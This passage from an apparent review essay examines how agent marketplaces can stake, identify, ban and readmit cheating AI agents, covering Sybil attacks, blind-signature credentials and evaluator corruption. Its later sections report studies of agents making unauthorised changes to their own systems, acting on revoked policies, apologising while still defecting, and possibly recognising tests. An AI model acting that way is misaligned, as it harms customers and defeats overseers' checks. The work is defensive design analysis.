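This model assumes that every thief loses its stake and that no honest agent does. If only half of all thefts led to a forfeit and a restart, an agent entrusted with 100 would have to deposit about 131 by the myopic calculation, which is more than the money it holds for its customers. If thefts always came to light but honest agents sometimes forfeited by mistake, a wrongful forfeit in 7 per cent of periods would wipe out the earnings of an honest agent with a stake of 61 and a profit of about 4 per period. At a stake of 8, the same error rate would take only about a tenth of its profit. Large deposits therefore require a much more reliable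 judge than small ones do.

Friedman and Resnick assumed that a central authority would do the judging, and preferred fees partly because people on the internet distrusted such authorities. On a marketplace that uses ERC-8183, the obvious judge is the evaluator who already approves payment. The client picks the evaluator, who has no deposit at risk, as Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*. If a stake depended on the same verdict, an evaluator's error would cost the provider its deposit as well as its payment.

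They ran the standard's escrow contract on a local test blockchain to see which errors could occur. The tasks involved documents that a program could check exactly for correctness. The test included 12 faulty submissions and 16 correct ones, all made on time. The three arrangements differed in who or what approved the work.

| Who approves the work | Faulty submissions paid | Correct submissions paid |
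|---|---|---|
| An appointed evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program, when the evaluator runs it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

Sun and colleagues constructed these cases to expose failures, so the counts do not measure how often evaluators go wrong in practice, but they do distinguish two kinds of error. Paying for faulty work corresponds to letting a cheat keep its stake, and refusing to pay for correct work corresponds to a wrongful forfeit. An automatic check eliminated the first kind but not the second, because an evaluator could still withhold approval by not responding. Under ERC-8183 the client gets its money back when the deadline passes, so the provider goes unpaid if the evaluator does nothing. A staking rule should therefore return the stake if no verdict arrives.

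For work that takes judgement, such as labelling data, a marketplace can appoint a jury whose members have money at stake. The arbitration service Kleros chooses jurors in proportion to their deposits, so nobody gains influence by splitting a deposit across many identities, though people can still gain influence by depositing more. Another method accepts a claim unless someone challenges it within a set time, which works only if someone is checking the claims. Adding evaluators helps less if they all run on the same language model, because they may all make the same mistake.

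Evaluators can also be corrupt. Mao and colleagues describe four ways to control the verdict. A provider can bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker can fill the pool of candidates with its own identities, or substitute its own evaluator before the blockchain has finished recording an appointment. These attacks mostly help cheating providers avoid forfeiting their deposits. Deposits can also be forfeited wrongly, because a customer that receives the deposit profits from rejecting good work. Destroying forfeited deposits, or paying them into a common fund, would remove that motive but leave real victims without compensation.

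A wrongful forfeit is hard to spot afterwards because the public record of a rejection looks the same whether or not the evaluator was right. To tell the difference, someone has to re-examine the work using the original instructions, the delivered result, the version of the test that the evaluator applied and the evidence behind the verdict. Sun and colleagues assessed eight workflow designs, and the basic version of each kept too little of this information for anyone to reconstruct the decision. Adding the missing inputs and procedure to the record made reconstruction possible, as long as nobody had altered the record since.

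A marketplace that keeps such records can have a second evaluator rejudge a random sample of forfeits, including those nobody has appealed. It can also submit work it already knows to be correct, as Sun and colleagues did in their test. The share of this work that evaluators reject is an estimate of how often honest agents lose their deposits.

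## Tying agents to identities they cannot replace

Dues, fees and stakes let a cheat return for a price, and a price high enough to deter rich operators can keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick think it is better to let players commit to a single identity. They propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. Each person can get only one per arena, which is a set of activities that share one record, such as a marketplace or a group of forums. The identifier does not reveal its owner's name.

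### One identifier per person

Suppose an intermediary that everyone trusts issues two kinds of identifier. Each player can have any number of ordinary identifiers but only one once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Players defect against anyone who uses an ordinary identifier and treat anyone who uses a once-in-a-lifetime identifier as they would if identities were fixed.

In the running game, a banned cheat can still return under an ordinary identifier, but everyone will defect against it and it will earn 0 a round, the same as an outcast. It therefore again loses the full expected 9 from a permanent ban. Honest newcomers no longer have to pay dues, because only a real newcomer can have a once-in-a-lifetime identifier with an empty record. With turnover at 0.1, dues reduce the population's gains from cooperation by 5 per cent, whereas here the only losses come from accidental mistakes. Differences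 in wealth also stop mattering, because a rich player cannot buy a second once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Players may decline to take one, but declining shows that they want to be able to abandon a bad record.

Even when agents cannot replace their identities, a permanent ban does not deter an agent from cheating if it expects to leave soon or can defraud a thousand customers before the first complaint.

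In this simple version, the intermediary knows who is behind every identifier. Friedman and Resnick prevent this with a blind signature, a cryptographic method they explain using an envelope and carbon paper. A player writes her new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks her signature and confirms that she has never requested a signed identifier before. It then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The player can show others the letter as proof that her identifier is genuine. The intermediary knows that she has an identifier but not which one.

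The electronic version uses pairs of keys. The owner signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The player creates a new pair for the arena and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number. She signs her request with the private key tied to her legal identity, and the intermediary signs the disguised key. She then removes the random factor, which leaves a valid signature on a key that the intermediary has never seen.

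A toy example using RSA, a common signature scheme, shows how the disguise is removed. The intermediary publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the third power, dividing by 33, and seeing whether the remainder is the original number.

Suppose the new public key is 5 and the random number is 2. The player computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7. The intermediary signs the 7 and returns 28. The player divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, the signature the intermediary would have put on 5. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28, and other pairs of key and random number would also have given 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

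The intermediary could still guess who holds each new identifier by watching which one appears just after each request. Friedman and Resnick advise players to wait a random length of time before using a new identifier. An operator that launches its agent as soon as the credential arrives loses this protection.

Lost private keys are harder to deal with because the intermediary does not know which identifier to cancel. If it replaces the key of a player who says she lost hers, she could end up with two identifiers. A banned player could make the same claim to get a new one. The intermediary can either refuse all replacements, which is harsh on honest people who lose their keys, or give up some of the privacy that blinding provides.

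Each arena can also have only one intermediary, unless competing intermediaries share their lists of who has already applied. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the monopoly under a contract that fixes the fee and turnaround time, with regular audits to check that nobody has received two identifiers.

### Who can vouch for uniqueness

The protocol assumes that each player starts with one key tied to a legal identity. Someone must first establish that link, and Douceur shows why participants in a large network cannot do it for themselves. A participant can learn whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties only by relying on a trusted authority, testing the identities itself, or taking the word of others.

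A test has to set a task that one party could not complete for two identities but that the weakest honest participant can complete for one. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore pass as ρ parties. For example, a puzzle that a hobbyist's laptop can solve would let a firm with the computing power of a thousand laptops hold a thousand identities.

Storage is a somewhat better test than computing, because the tester can ask each identity to keep a large file and later request random excerpts. An attacker then has to store a separate file for every identity it runs. However, honest participants also have to give up most of their storage. The test also does not stop re-registration, since a defector can delete the old identity's file to make room for the new one's.

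Vouching fails for a different reason. If a network admits any identity that three existing members support, three colluding members can admit as many false identities as they like. Even one weak attacker can gain several identities if members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members and a requirement of five vouchers, the attacker can divide the members into 20 groups of five and present a different identity to each group in turn. Each identity gets five vouchers, so everyone accepts all 20.

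Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. Some systems depend on such an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that derived each machine's identity from its internet address, and so relied on the body that allocates addresses. A change to the addressing rules, proposed for privacy reasons, would have removed much of the network's protection against Sybil attacks.

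Douceur's argument requires an authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party receives exactly one identity. An authority can check people's birth records, passports or biometrics, but software has no equivalent.

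A network can also let agents vouch for one another but limit how much each endorsement counts. *AgentValve* does this for payments between agents. Each agent states how much it is willing to risk on each agent it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose two honest agents each extend a limit of 10 to a cheat. Honest buyers can then lose at most 20 in total to the cheat and its false identities, however many it creates and however much they vouch for one another. If a buyer complains, the system permanently removes the part of the limits that the payment used. A cheat that returns under a new name gains nothing until some honest agent trusts it again.

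In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. But newcomers still need someone to trust them first. In *AgentValve*, a new seller can get its first link by paying a fee to one of a set of pre-trusted agents, so the system still relies on an entry fee and a small authority.

### What to make unique

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose identifying an agent by four things together: its model, its behaviour, its cryptographic key, and the human who delegated authority to it. In their threat model, an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. To last, a ban has to apply to something the attacker cannot replace as easily.

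A cryptographic key does not tie an agent to one identity, because anyone can generate another key. A key does prove that two messages come from the same holder, which makes it hard for an agent to claim another's good record, but it does not prove that two keys have different holders.

Ramil and colleagues identify a model by its hash, a short code computed from the model itself. Banning a hash would also shut out honest agents that share the model, and a cheat could escape the ban by retraining its model slightly, which changes the hash. Records of behaviour can reveal that someone has swapped the model behind a trusted name, which is what Ramil and colleagues want them for. Bans based on these records would have similar problems, because two copies of one agent behave alike and a cheat can change how it behaves.

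Tying an identity to the running agent works no better, because an operator can stop the agent, copy it or restart it with different instructions. This problem remains even if a language-model agent has a stable identity to bind. Ramil and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably tell apart thousands of agents with the same structure.

The remaining option is to tie agents to their operators. A person or firm can own any number of keys, models and agents, but a person is still only one person. Ramil and colleagues tie each agent to a human through a signed delegation that expires after a set time. The human logs in with existing tools, such as an account with a large internet company or a self-issued identifier. People can have several accounts or identifiers, so the delegation shows that someone is responsible for the agent, but not that they have only one account.

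An operator with only one identity can still run many agents, and a firm may have good reasons to run hundreds. The firm could hold one root credential and give each agent a separate name under it. A marketplace could then ban a single agent for a fault in its configuration, and the whole firm for deliberate or repeated cheating. The marketplace would have to count offences for each operator as well as for each agent, because otherwise an operator with a hundred agents could cheat once with each.

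### What a banned party has to replace

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for public registries, requires the least of an operator who wants a new identity. Each identity is a token, a unique entry on the blockchain that its holder can sell. A banned operator can return by registering a new entry, and needs a new wallet only if others are watching the old one. Operators can also register identities in bulk, and Xiong and colleagues found one Ethereum transaction that created 182 of them.

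Because the tokens are transferable, a banned operator can also return by buying a name with a good record. On Ethereum's discussion forum for the standard, one developer objected that an agent may not perform the same way after somebody buys it. Friedman and Resnick do cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which being able to sell a name privately on leaving gives its owner a reason to keep its record clean until then. But a credential meant to enforce bans should still not be transferable.

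*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled system, in which a central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and their agents. A user signs up with an email address, and an outside identity service confirms that the user is human. The user can then register agents and signs a statement tying each one to a particular device. Each agent's name includes the user's name. An agent cannot register other agents.

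This makes copying much less useful for evading a ban. If an agent copies itself and the user doesn't register the copy, the copy has only the original's name and keys. Other agents therefore see the two as one, and a ban on the original applies to both. The copies also share the original's limit on contacts with any given agent. But the limit applies separately to each agent contacted, so it does not restrict how many different partners a cheat can reach before the first report.

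Syros and colleagues overstate how well registration prevents Sybil attacks. Their design uses an outside service to confirm that a user is human, but does not require the service to check whether that person already has an account under another email address. They tested eight kinds of attack, including one in which an agent tried to register copies of itself, and always assumed that the attacker could not get past the human check. The tests therefore show that the system stops an agent from creating new identities by itself, but not that it stops a person from doing so.

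SAGA also leaves exclusion to individual users. Each user sets a policy for each of their agents that lists who may contact it, and can block a single agent or every agent belonging to one user. Users cannot deactivate one another's agents. Without a shared list of offenders, blocking is victim-only punishment, which barely affects a cheat in a market of 100. The policy also controls only incoming contact, so it would not have helped the customer in the opening case, who approached the labelling agent.

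A policy that lists only known partners makes new names useless, because the Provider turns away any agent that matches no rule, including honest newcomers.

A stricter design ties each agent to its human operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes two parts that such a design needs. The first is proof of personhood, which gives each human at most one root credential. The second is a visible link from each agent to its human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. For proof of personhood, websites that try to stop people from opening several accounts already use state documents, phone numbers and payment cards, but these methods are hard to scale.

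| Design | What the ban applies to | What a banned operator needs to return |
|---|---|---|
| Open registry (ERC-8004) | One registry entry, or a wallet | A new entry and wallet, or somebody else's entry |
| SAGA, ban on one agent | The agent's name and keys, including any copies | Another agent name under the same user |
| SAGA, ban on a user | The user's account | Another email address that passes the human check |
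| Credential for a verified firm | The legal entity | Another company |
| One credential per verified person | The person, within one arena | Another person's credential |

A company is easier to replace than a person. If a marketplace bans only the legal entity, its owners can set up another, and the cost of doing so becomes the identity cost C. To prevent this, the issuer would have to record who controls each company and treat companies under common control as one party.

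### Acting through somebody else

Even a perfect issuer can guarantee only one credential per person and does not know who will use each one. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that someone could collect several identifiers by using other people's true identities, but they expect most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs.

A person can lend a credential without handing over the key to her legal identity. She can apply for one in an arena where she has no plans to trade and give away only that credential, so she loses nothing. With blind signatures, nobody can trace the credential back to her if the borrower cheats.

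If agents can borrow credentials, they can pay for a new identity even when they can't replace their own. In the running example, the scheme works as long as a borrowed credential costs more than about 1.11 for each defection. A marketplace can raise the price by limiting what each new operator can take on, or by requiring a stake that the lender or borrower would forfeit.

It can also hold people who lend their credentials responsible for what others do with them. A firm that let an outsider use its verified account would then risk a ban on all its own agents. Holding lenders responsible requires a visible link between the credential and the person, which weakens the privacy that blind signatures provide.

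An agent can misbehave without the consent of the person whose credential it uses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an attacker can take control of other parties' agents and act through them. A ban then excludes the victim, and the attacker moves on to another one. The marketplace needs a quick way to suspend a stolen credential and restore its owner's standing afterwards.

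Legitimate platforms make it harder to tell who operates an agent. Xiong and colleagues found that a registration account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Another platform, Olas, keeps 605 identities in a shared contract. Neither platform necessarily operates all the agents it registers. Banning every agent registered by the same wallet would therefore punish unrelated operators on such platforms, and it would miss a cheat who used a separate wallet for each agent.

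### Privacy and open entry

An operator that uses one identifier everywhere lets others combine what they know about it. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a member of an Alcoholics Anonymous group who does not want comments made there linked to comments made elsewhere. Similarly, a competitor could work out a firm's suppliers and plans from the public record of its purchasing agents.

The wider the arena, the more information others can combine about a participant. A wider arena also strengthens a ban, because a banned agent cannot move to another marketplace within it. Friedman and Resnick note that if several support groups shared one arena, an impostor could disrupt only one of them before the others shut her out. They expect people to choose narrower arenas where anonymity matters more.

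The designs also differ in who learns the operator's identity. In SAGA, the Provider knows each user's email address and each agent's device and network address, and Syros and colleagues allow that it may try to learn from the traffic it sees. If an agent is visibly linked to a human principal, every trading partner learns who is behind it. A blind signature hides the operator from both the Provider and trading partners. A marketplace could still ban the operator's pseudonym and every agent registered under it, but a defrauded customer would not know whom to sue.

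Requiring credentials also keeps some honest people out. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, an honest operator who cannot get a once-in-a-lifetime identifier does worse than a newcomer paying dues, because the newcomer is eventually accepted. Operators of self-hosted agents are in this position today. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to agents they do not control.

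Even an informal check can discourage newcomers. Friedman and Resnick retell a press report about a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Members had been writing for months to a girl who said she was 15, and many stopped posting after they discovered the deception. Members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove that they had premature babies, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

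### Registries and bans in practice

Most of the measured evidence comes from open registries. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record under ERC-8004 on three blockchains, from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
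| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Four in five registered agents had no feedback. After the suspect reviews were removed, about 6,000 agents, or 3.5 per cent of those registered, still had feedback. Because so few agents have a credible record, an exclusion rule that relies on these records can seldom distinguish a returning cheat from an honest agent that nobody has reviewed.

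Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source suggests common control but does not prove it, since one service may fund many customers' wallets. For agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones typically raised the displayed score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. If the flagged reviews were dishonest, some may have harmed agents that had done nothing wrong.

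The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it can only check the wallet address, so owners can evade the rule by using a second wallet. Reviewers also do not have to prove that they dealt with the agent. At least 98.7 per cent of the records on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, one reviewer had left 1,181 records about a single agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal rather than each address, by grouping reviewers who share a source of funds or a verified identity.

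A bad record also seldom follows an agent from one blockchain to another. Only 629 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 0.4 per cent, declared that they were registered on more than one main network, and Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of agents registered on several networks. The number of identities keeps growing, and according to *AgentValve*, blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026.

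*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals, an average of about 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not in itself deceptive, but it means that banning one account might achieve little. The average operator who lost one agent to a ban would still have about 87 others, each with its own name.

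Systems that verify operators are less developed. The identity standards are mature, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* found no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials and no deployed reputation system that resists Sybil attacks. It compares the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates free and automatic. The comparison is only partial, because a website certificate shows who controls an address but does not show whether they control others. Credentials are also difficult to cancel without a central service. Current systems make them expire quickly instead, which does not suit agents that run for months.

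Ethereum's standards for agents are also at an early stage. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the 13 standards that deal directly with AI agents had reached final status, although it notes that developers often use drafts in production.

Payment networks are further along. Since January 2026, holders of some Australian bank cards have been able to authorise an agent to make purchases through Mastercard, and the merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made the payment. The card ties the agent to a customer whom a bank has identified. This helps a marketplace exclude dishonest buyers, but the cheat in the opening case was a seller. A marketplace could get a similar check on sellers by paying them only through verified bank accounts.

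There are few documented cases of banned AI agents returning, partly because an agent that returns successfully looks like a newcomer. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes how volunteer editors stopped an agent named Tom from contributing to Wikipedia. Tom then complained about the decision in several posts on its own blog, and wrote that it could no longer reply on Wikipedia's discussion page. The ban worked on Wikipedia but did not stop Tom from publishing elsewhere.

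The woman who moved between online support groups is still one of the clearer examples of repeated return. Marketplaces that verify operators could collect better evidence by recording how often banned operators reapply and how often checks on new applicants uncover old bans. These counts would be minimums because they would miss operators who return through somebody else.

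## Readmitting an excluded agent and checking that it has changed

Ali and Miller showed that the prospect of readmission gives victims a reason to report defections. But if readmission is automatic, players who defected by mistake return on the same terms as players who will defect again at the first opportunity. An apology can help a group tell the two kinds of player apart, but only under certain conditions.

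### Apologies and fake apologies

Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018), in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, model guilt as a strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They use the payoffs of the running game with 1 added to each. In most of their simulations, a pair plays for 20 rounds on average, and one move in a hundred goes wrong. If both players use the grim trigger, one slip ends their cooperation for good. A "guilt-prone" player also uses the grim trigger, but it apologises after a slip and forgives a partner who apologises.

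Fakers exploit this forgiveness by always defecting and then apologising so that the partner will cooperate again. A guilt-prone player's apology always succeeds, while a faker's succeeds with probability p. Each apology lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

This cost hurts fakers more, because a faker has to apologise again after each round of exploitation, while a guilt-prone player pays once and gets a long stretch of cooperation. Suppose that in the running game an agent in bad standing can regain everyone's trust by paying c. Forgiveness then gives a cheat the same thing as a new name, so c, like an identity cost, has to be above about 1.11 before cooperating earns more than defecting and apologising every round.

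The apology's cost, c, can be lower if the group sometimes recognises a fake apology and permanently excludes the agent that made it. If the group detects one fake in twenty, c only has to exceed about 0.53. If it detects more than one in eleven, c can be zero.

Rosenstock and O’Connor find the same trade-off when more successful strategies spread. The harder an apology is to fake, the less payoff an apologiser has to give up for guilt-prone players to resist fakers. This loss can also be smaller when encounters last longer. A population of fakers is never stable, because defectors who don't apologise avoid the loss. A population of defectors is always stable, so apology may never arise, though it can last once it is common.

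A set of 10,000 simulations included cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers. When fake apologies worked 95 per cent of the time, guilt-prone players did best if each apology deducted 0.4 from the player's payoff, less than half of what a player gains from one round of mutual cooperation. When fakes worked 90 per cent of the time, the best deduction was 0.2. When fakes worked less often than that, any deduction made things worse, because it applied to sincere players too. Guilt-prone players also did better when the deduction was larger for fakers. A marketplace could do something similar by asking for a larger deposit from an operator that cannot show what it has changed.

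### A warning before the ban

Rosenstock and O'Connor leave it to the offender to make the first move. Noblit and Henrich (2023), in *The Evolution of Ostracism in Human Societies*, start from ethnographic evidence that groups often make the first move by imposing a light sanction or urging the defector to reform. The groups then ostracize defectors who do not reform. In their evolutionary model of a public goods game, "contrite" defectors respond to punishment by cooperating and "recalcitrant" defectors ignore it.

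In the model in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change* (Noblit and Hadfield, 2023), simple ostracizing strategies cannot spread in a population of recalcitrant defectors, and they cannot help contrite defectors spread either. Ordinary punishers also fail against recalcitrant defectors at first, but they can succeed indirectly. Punishment leaves recalcitrant defectors worse off than contrite ones, so the contrite defectors spread, and punishers can then invade.

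Immediate exclusion probably rules out this approach because it removes both contrite and recalcitrant defectors before the contrite ones can respond. In the running game, a permanent ban after the first offence leaves each defector with a payoff of 2. If the group gives a warning first, a contrite defector's expected payoff is 2 + 9 = 11, while a recalcitrant one defects once more and has an expected payoff of 3.8.

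In Sasaki and Uchida's model, simple exclusion could spread among defectors. But excluders in the model profit immediately, and groups play only once, so defectors have no chance to reform.

Noblit and Henrich's more successful strategy sanctions a defector lightly, then ostracizes it if it defects again. The first sanction can be light because the threat of ostracism makes the defector cooperate afterwards. When recalcitrant defectors can appear, this strategy sustains cooperation more efficiently than sanctions alone.

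Warnings are harder to use when agents can replace their identities, because each new name brings a new warning. If the first offence carries no penalty, an agent can defect twice under each name before it needs another. In the running game, the identity cost must then exceed about 2.35 to make this unprofitable, compared with 1.11 without warnings. Even an agent with a fixed identity gains by cheating once and then staying honest, which earns it 11, compared with 10 for being honest throughout. A marketplace that gives warnings should therefore take back the gain from the first offence, and count warnings by operator where it can.

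### Returning after a vote

People who come back may also resent those who excluded them. *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) reports an experiment with 208 participants in Lyon, who played in fixed groups of four for 20 periods. Each period, the group's account started with 20 units for every active member. Each member could withdraw up to 20 units, and each unit left in the account paid 0.4 to every member. With all four members active, each earned 32 if nobody withdrew anything and 20 if everyone withdrew the maximum. A member who withdrew the maximum while the others withdrew nothing earned 44.

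Members then saw what each of the others had taken and could vote to exclude any of them, which took two votes. An excluded member earned 10 a period, could watch what the others did, and returned automatically to the same group under the same number. Exclusion lasted one period in some groups and three in others. In a third set, the voters chose a length of one to three periods, and in a fourth, nobody could exclude anyone.

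Members took an average of 16.9 units when exclusion was impossible, 10.1 when it lasted one period, 7.3 when voters chose the length, and 5.0 when it lasted three periods. In the first period, withdrawals did not differ significantly among the three arrangements with exclusion, so the advantage of longer exclusion emerged only as the game went on. Average earnings were about the same in all four arrangements, because low earnings during exclusion offset the higher earnings of members who stayed in their groups when exclusion was possible.

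When the experimenters fixed the length of exclusion, people excluded for three periods took about 4 units less on their return than people excluded for one, after controlling for what they had taken before and what the rest of the group was taking. When the group chose the length, people excluded for two or three periods took about 3 units *more* than those excluded for one. Solda and Villeval point out that selection may explain part of this reversal, because voters gave the longest exclusions to the worst offenders. Returning members may also have been angry or trying to recover lost earnings.

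Some returning members voted at once to exclude every other active member of the group. The table gives the share who did so.

| Length of exclusion | Length fixed by the experimenters | Length chosen by the group |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 43% | 8% |
| Two periods | Not used | 50% |
| Three periods | 27% | 46% |

After statistical controls, the two fixed lengths of exclusion did not differ significantly. A one-period exclusion led to much less revenge when the group could have chosen a longer one. Solda and Villeval conclude that the intentions people see behind a punishment matter more than its length.

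If software agents behave like the participants in the experiment, a marketplace could apply fixed, published terms for serious offences and, where it has discretion, say when it has chosen the milder sanction. An agent can retaliate without feeling anger, because its operator can instruct it to complain about whoever reported it. The marketplace could temporarily give less weight to a returning agent's complaints about its accusers. However, the participants could not return under a new number, as an AI agent can under a new identity, and they did not have to show that they had changed.

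### Words and repairs

A language model gives up almost nothing by writing an apology. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that apologised went on to cooperate. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each copy decide whether to apologise, showed both copies what each had decided, and asked for their next moves. They ran 8,640 of these games across four commercial models.

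Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on part of the other agent's penalty. When an agent offered this compensation after defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation followed with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Claude or Mistral.

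Even a costly apology was therefore an unreliable sign in this test. But the penalties were only figures in a prompt, and each game ended after the next move, so the agents had no long period of cooperation to regain. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, the prospect of regaining that cooperation makes a costly apology worthwhile for sincere players.

An agent's ability to repeat a new rule is weak evidence that it will follow the rule. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave agents facts and values about themselves and tested recall separately from behaviour. One fact was the name of the agent's predecessor. Agents gave the name in all 48 trials when asked for it directly, but in only one of 48 when asked to describe themselves. Similarly, an agent may recite a rule against taking payment for work it hasn't delivered but fail to apply it when a customer pays.

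An operator can edit an agent's instructions, tools or memory, or replace its model, which changes the agent much more directly than a group can change a person. Other parties may be able to check such a change, but they need to know whether it covered everything that contributed to the offence.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that made unauthorised changes to its own system. Within 18 hours, a second agent assigned to oversee it had removed the software the first agent installed and added a zero-tolerance policy to the first agent's configuration, which the first agent acknowledged. But the overseer missed 107 folders of added skills and a damaged index, which hid 17 of the first agent's original skills. A full review corrected both problems three days after the incident.

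Bad instructions can also remain in memory. In experiments in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents retrieved revoked policies, and some acted on them. When one agent recorded its unsafe decision in a journal, a second agent repeated the decision in 42 of 62 runs, even though it had not retrieved the revoked policy itself. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13 of 62.

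A repair may therefore have to extend to the operator's other agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists what a repair should cover, including memories and summaries made from them, search indices, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans and shared files. It advises operators to isolate the affected material and record where it came from before deleting anything, because the repair can otherwise destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

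### Four kinds of evidence

A marketplace can ask for a certified report of the agent's configuration, test the agent again, readmit it for small jobs only, or require its operator to vouch for it. The table compares these four options.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | If the operator later swaps a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested configuration | The agent is running an approved version | Whether that version behaves well | The evidence is out of date until the next check |
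| Repeat testing | The tested version behaved well in the test cases | Other cases, and agents that recognise a test | The results describe a version no longer in use |
| Probation at low stakes | The agent completes small real jobs | Whether it would cheat for more money | The new version inherits trust it did not earn |
| Operator's guarantee | The operator will pay if the agent cheats | What caused the offence and whether anyone fixed it | It still protects customers, unless it covers only the old version |

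Attestation is the most direct way to detect a swap. In Nguyen and Husain (2026), *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, an agent's credentials record its approved model and tools and a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions). The organisation that receives a request compares this record with what the agent is currently running. In simulated attacks, adding this comparison raised the share of agents stopped from 0 to 100 per cent for swapped models and from 27 to 100 per cent for altered system prompts. Without it, the system did not stop agents with swapped models because their keys and certificates were still valid.

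In this design, the agent's operator decides which configuration counts as approved. That protects an honest operator against tampering, but a dishonest one could approve a configuration that cheats. For readmission, the marketplace rather than the operator would have to approve the repaired version. The simulation also checked each request only once, on entry, so agents that handled the request later were not checked.

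A dishonest operator might also falsify the report, but special hardware can make this harder. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a report of the software loaded into it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the report combines a hash of the initial code and configuration with a challenge chosen by the checker, so an operator cannot reuse an old report. The signed report shows what software started up, provided the checker trusts the hardware's manufacturer. The system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) extends such reports to the language model, any add-on weights, the agent's code and the user's input.

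An agent can also go wrong without any change to its software. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that increasingly follows text it has retrieved instead of its instructions. Its model, tools, credentials and configuration all stay the same, so attesting them would not reveal the problem. The paper proposes a response that resembles probation, in which the agent may still propose orders of up to $1,000 but can no longer execute them itself.

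The marketplace can check the agent's behaviour by testing it repeatedly in the situation in which it cheated. For example, it could place hundreds of varied jobs with payment in advance and see whether the agent delivers. If the agent passes all 300 of 300 independent tests, the marketplace can be 95 per cent confident that it would cheat in fewer than 1 per cent of similar cases. This holds only if the agent can't distinguish the tests from real jobs, so the marketplace should send them from ordinary customer accounts. If passing is a matter of judgement, the result also depends on the judge. When Zhao and Zhao had two language models grade the same answers, the average scores differed by 12.5 percentage points.

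Testing and attestation are more useful together, because the marketplace can record a hash of the version it tested and require proof that the same version is serving customers. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes evidence that expires and is valid for only one action. A marketplace could require such evidence for large jobs and accept older evidence for small ones.

An agent's memory changes as the agent works, so a hash of it will soon stop matching an earlier one. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) describes a program that checks whether changes to an agent's stored state were authorised and classifies each case as valid, invalid or indeterminate. The program classified all 1,152 constructed cases correctly, but the paper reports no experiment with real agents.

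Probation is best at detecting faults the operator has failed to fix, since a faulty agent will probably fail on small jobs too. It is much less effective at detecting an agent that is waiting for a larger opportunity to cheat. Sirur and Muller's most successful attackers completed their honest deals first, and a cheat on probation can do the same. Probation still reduces what the cheat earns, so it can serve as the penalty attached to an apology even when it reveals nothing about the agent's intentions.

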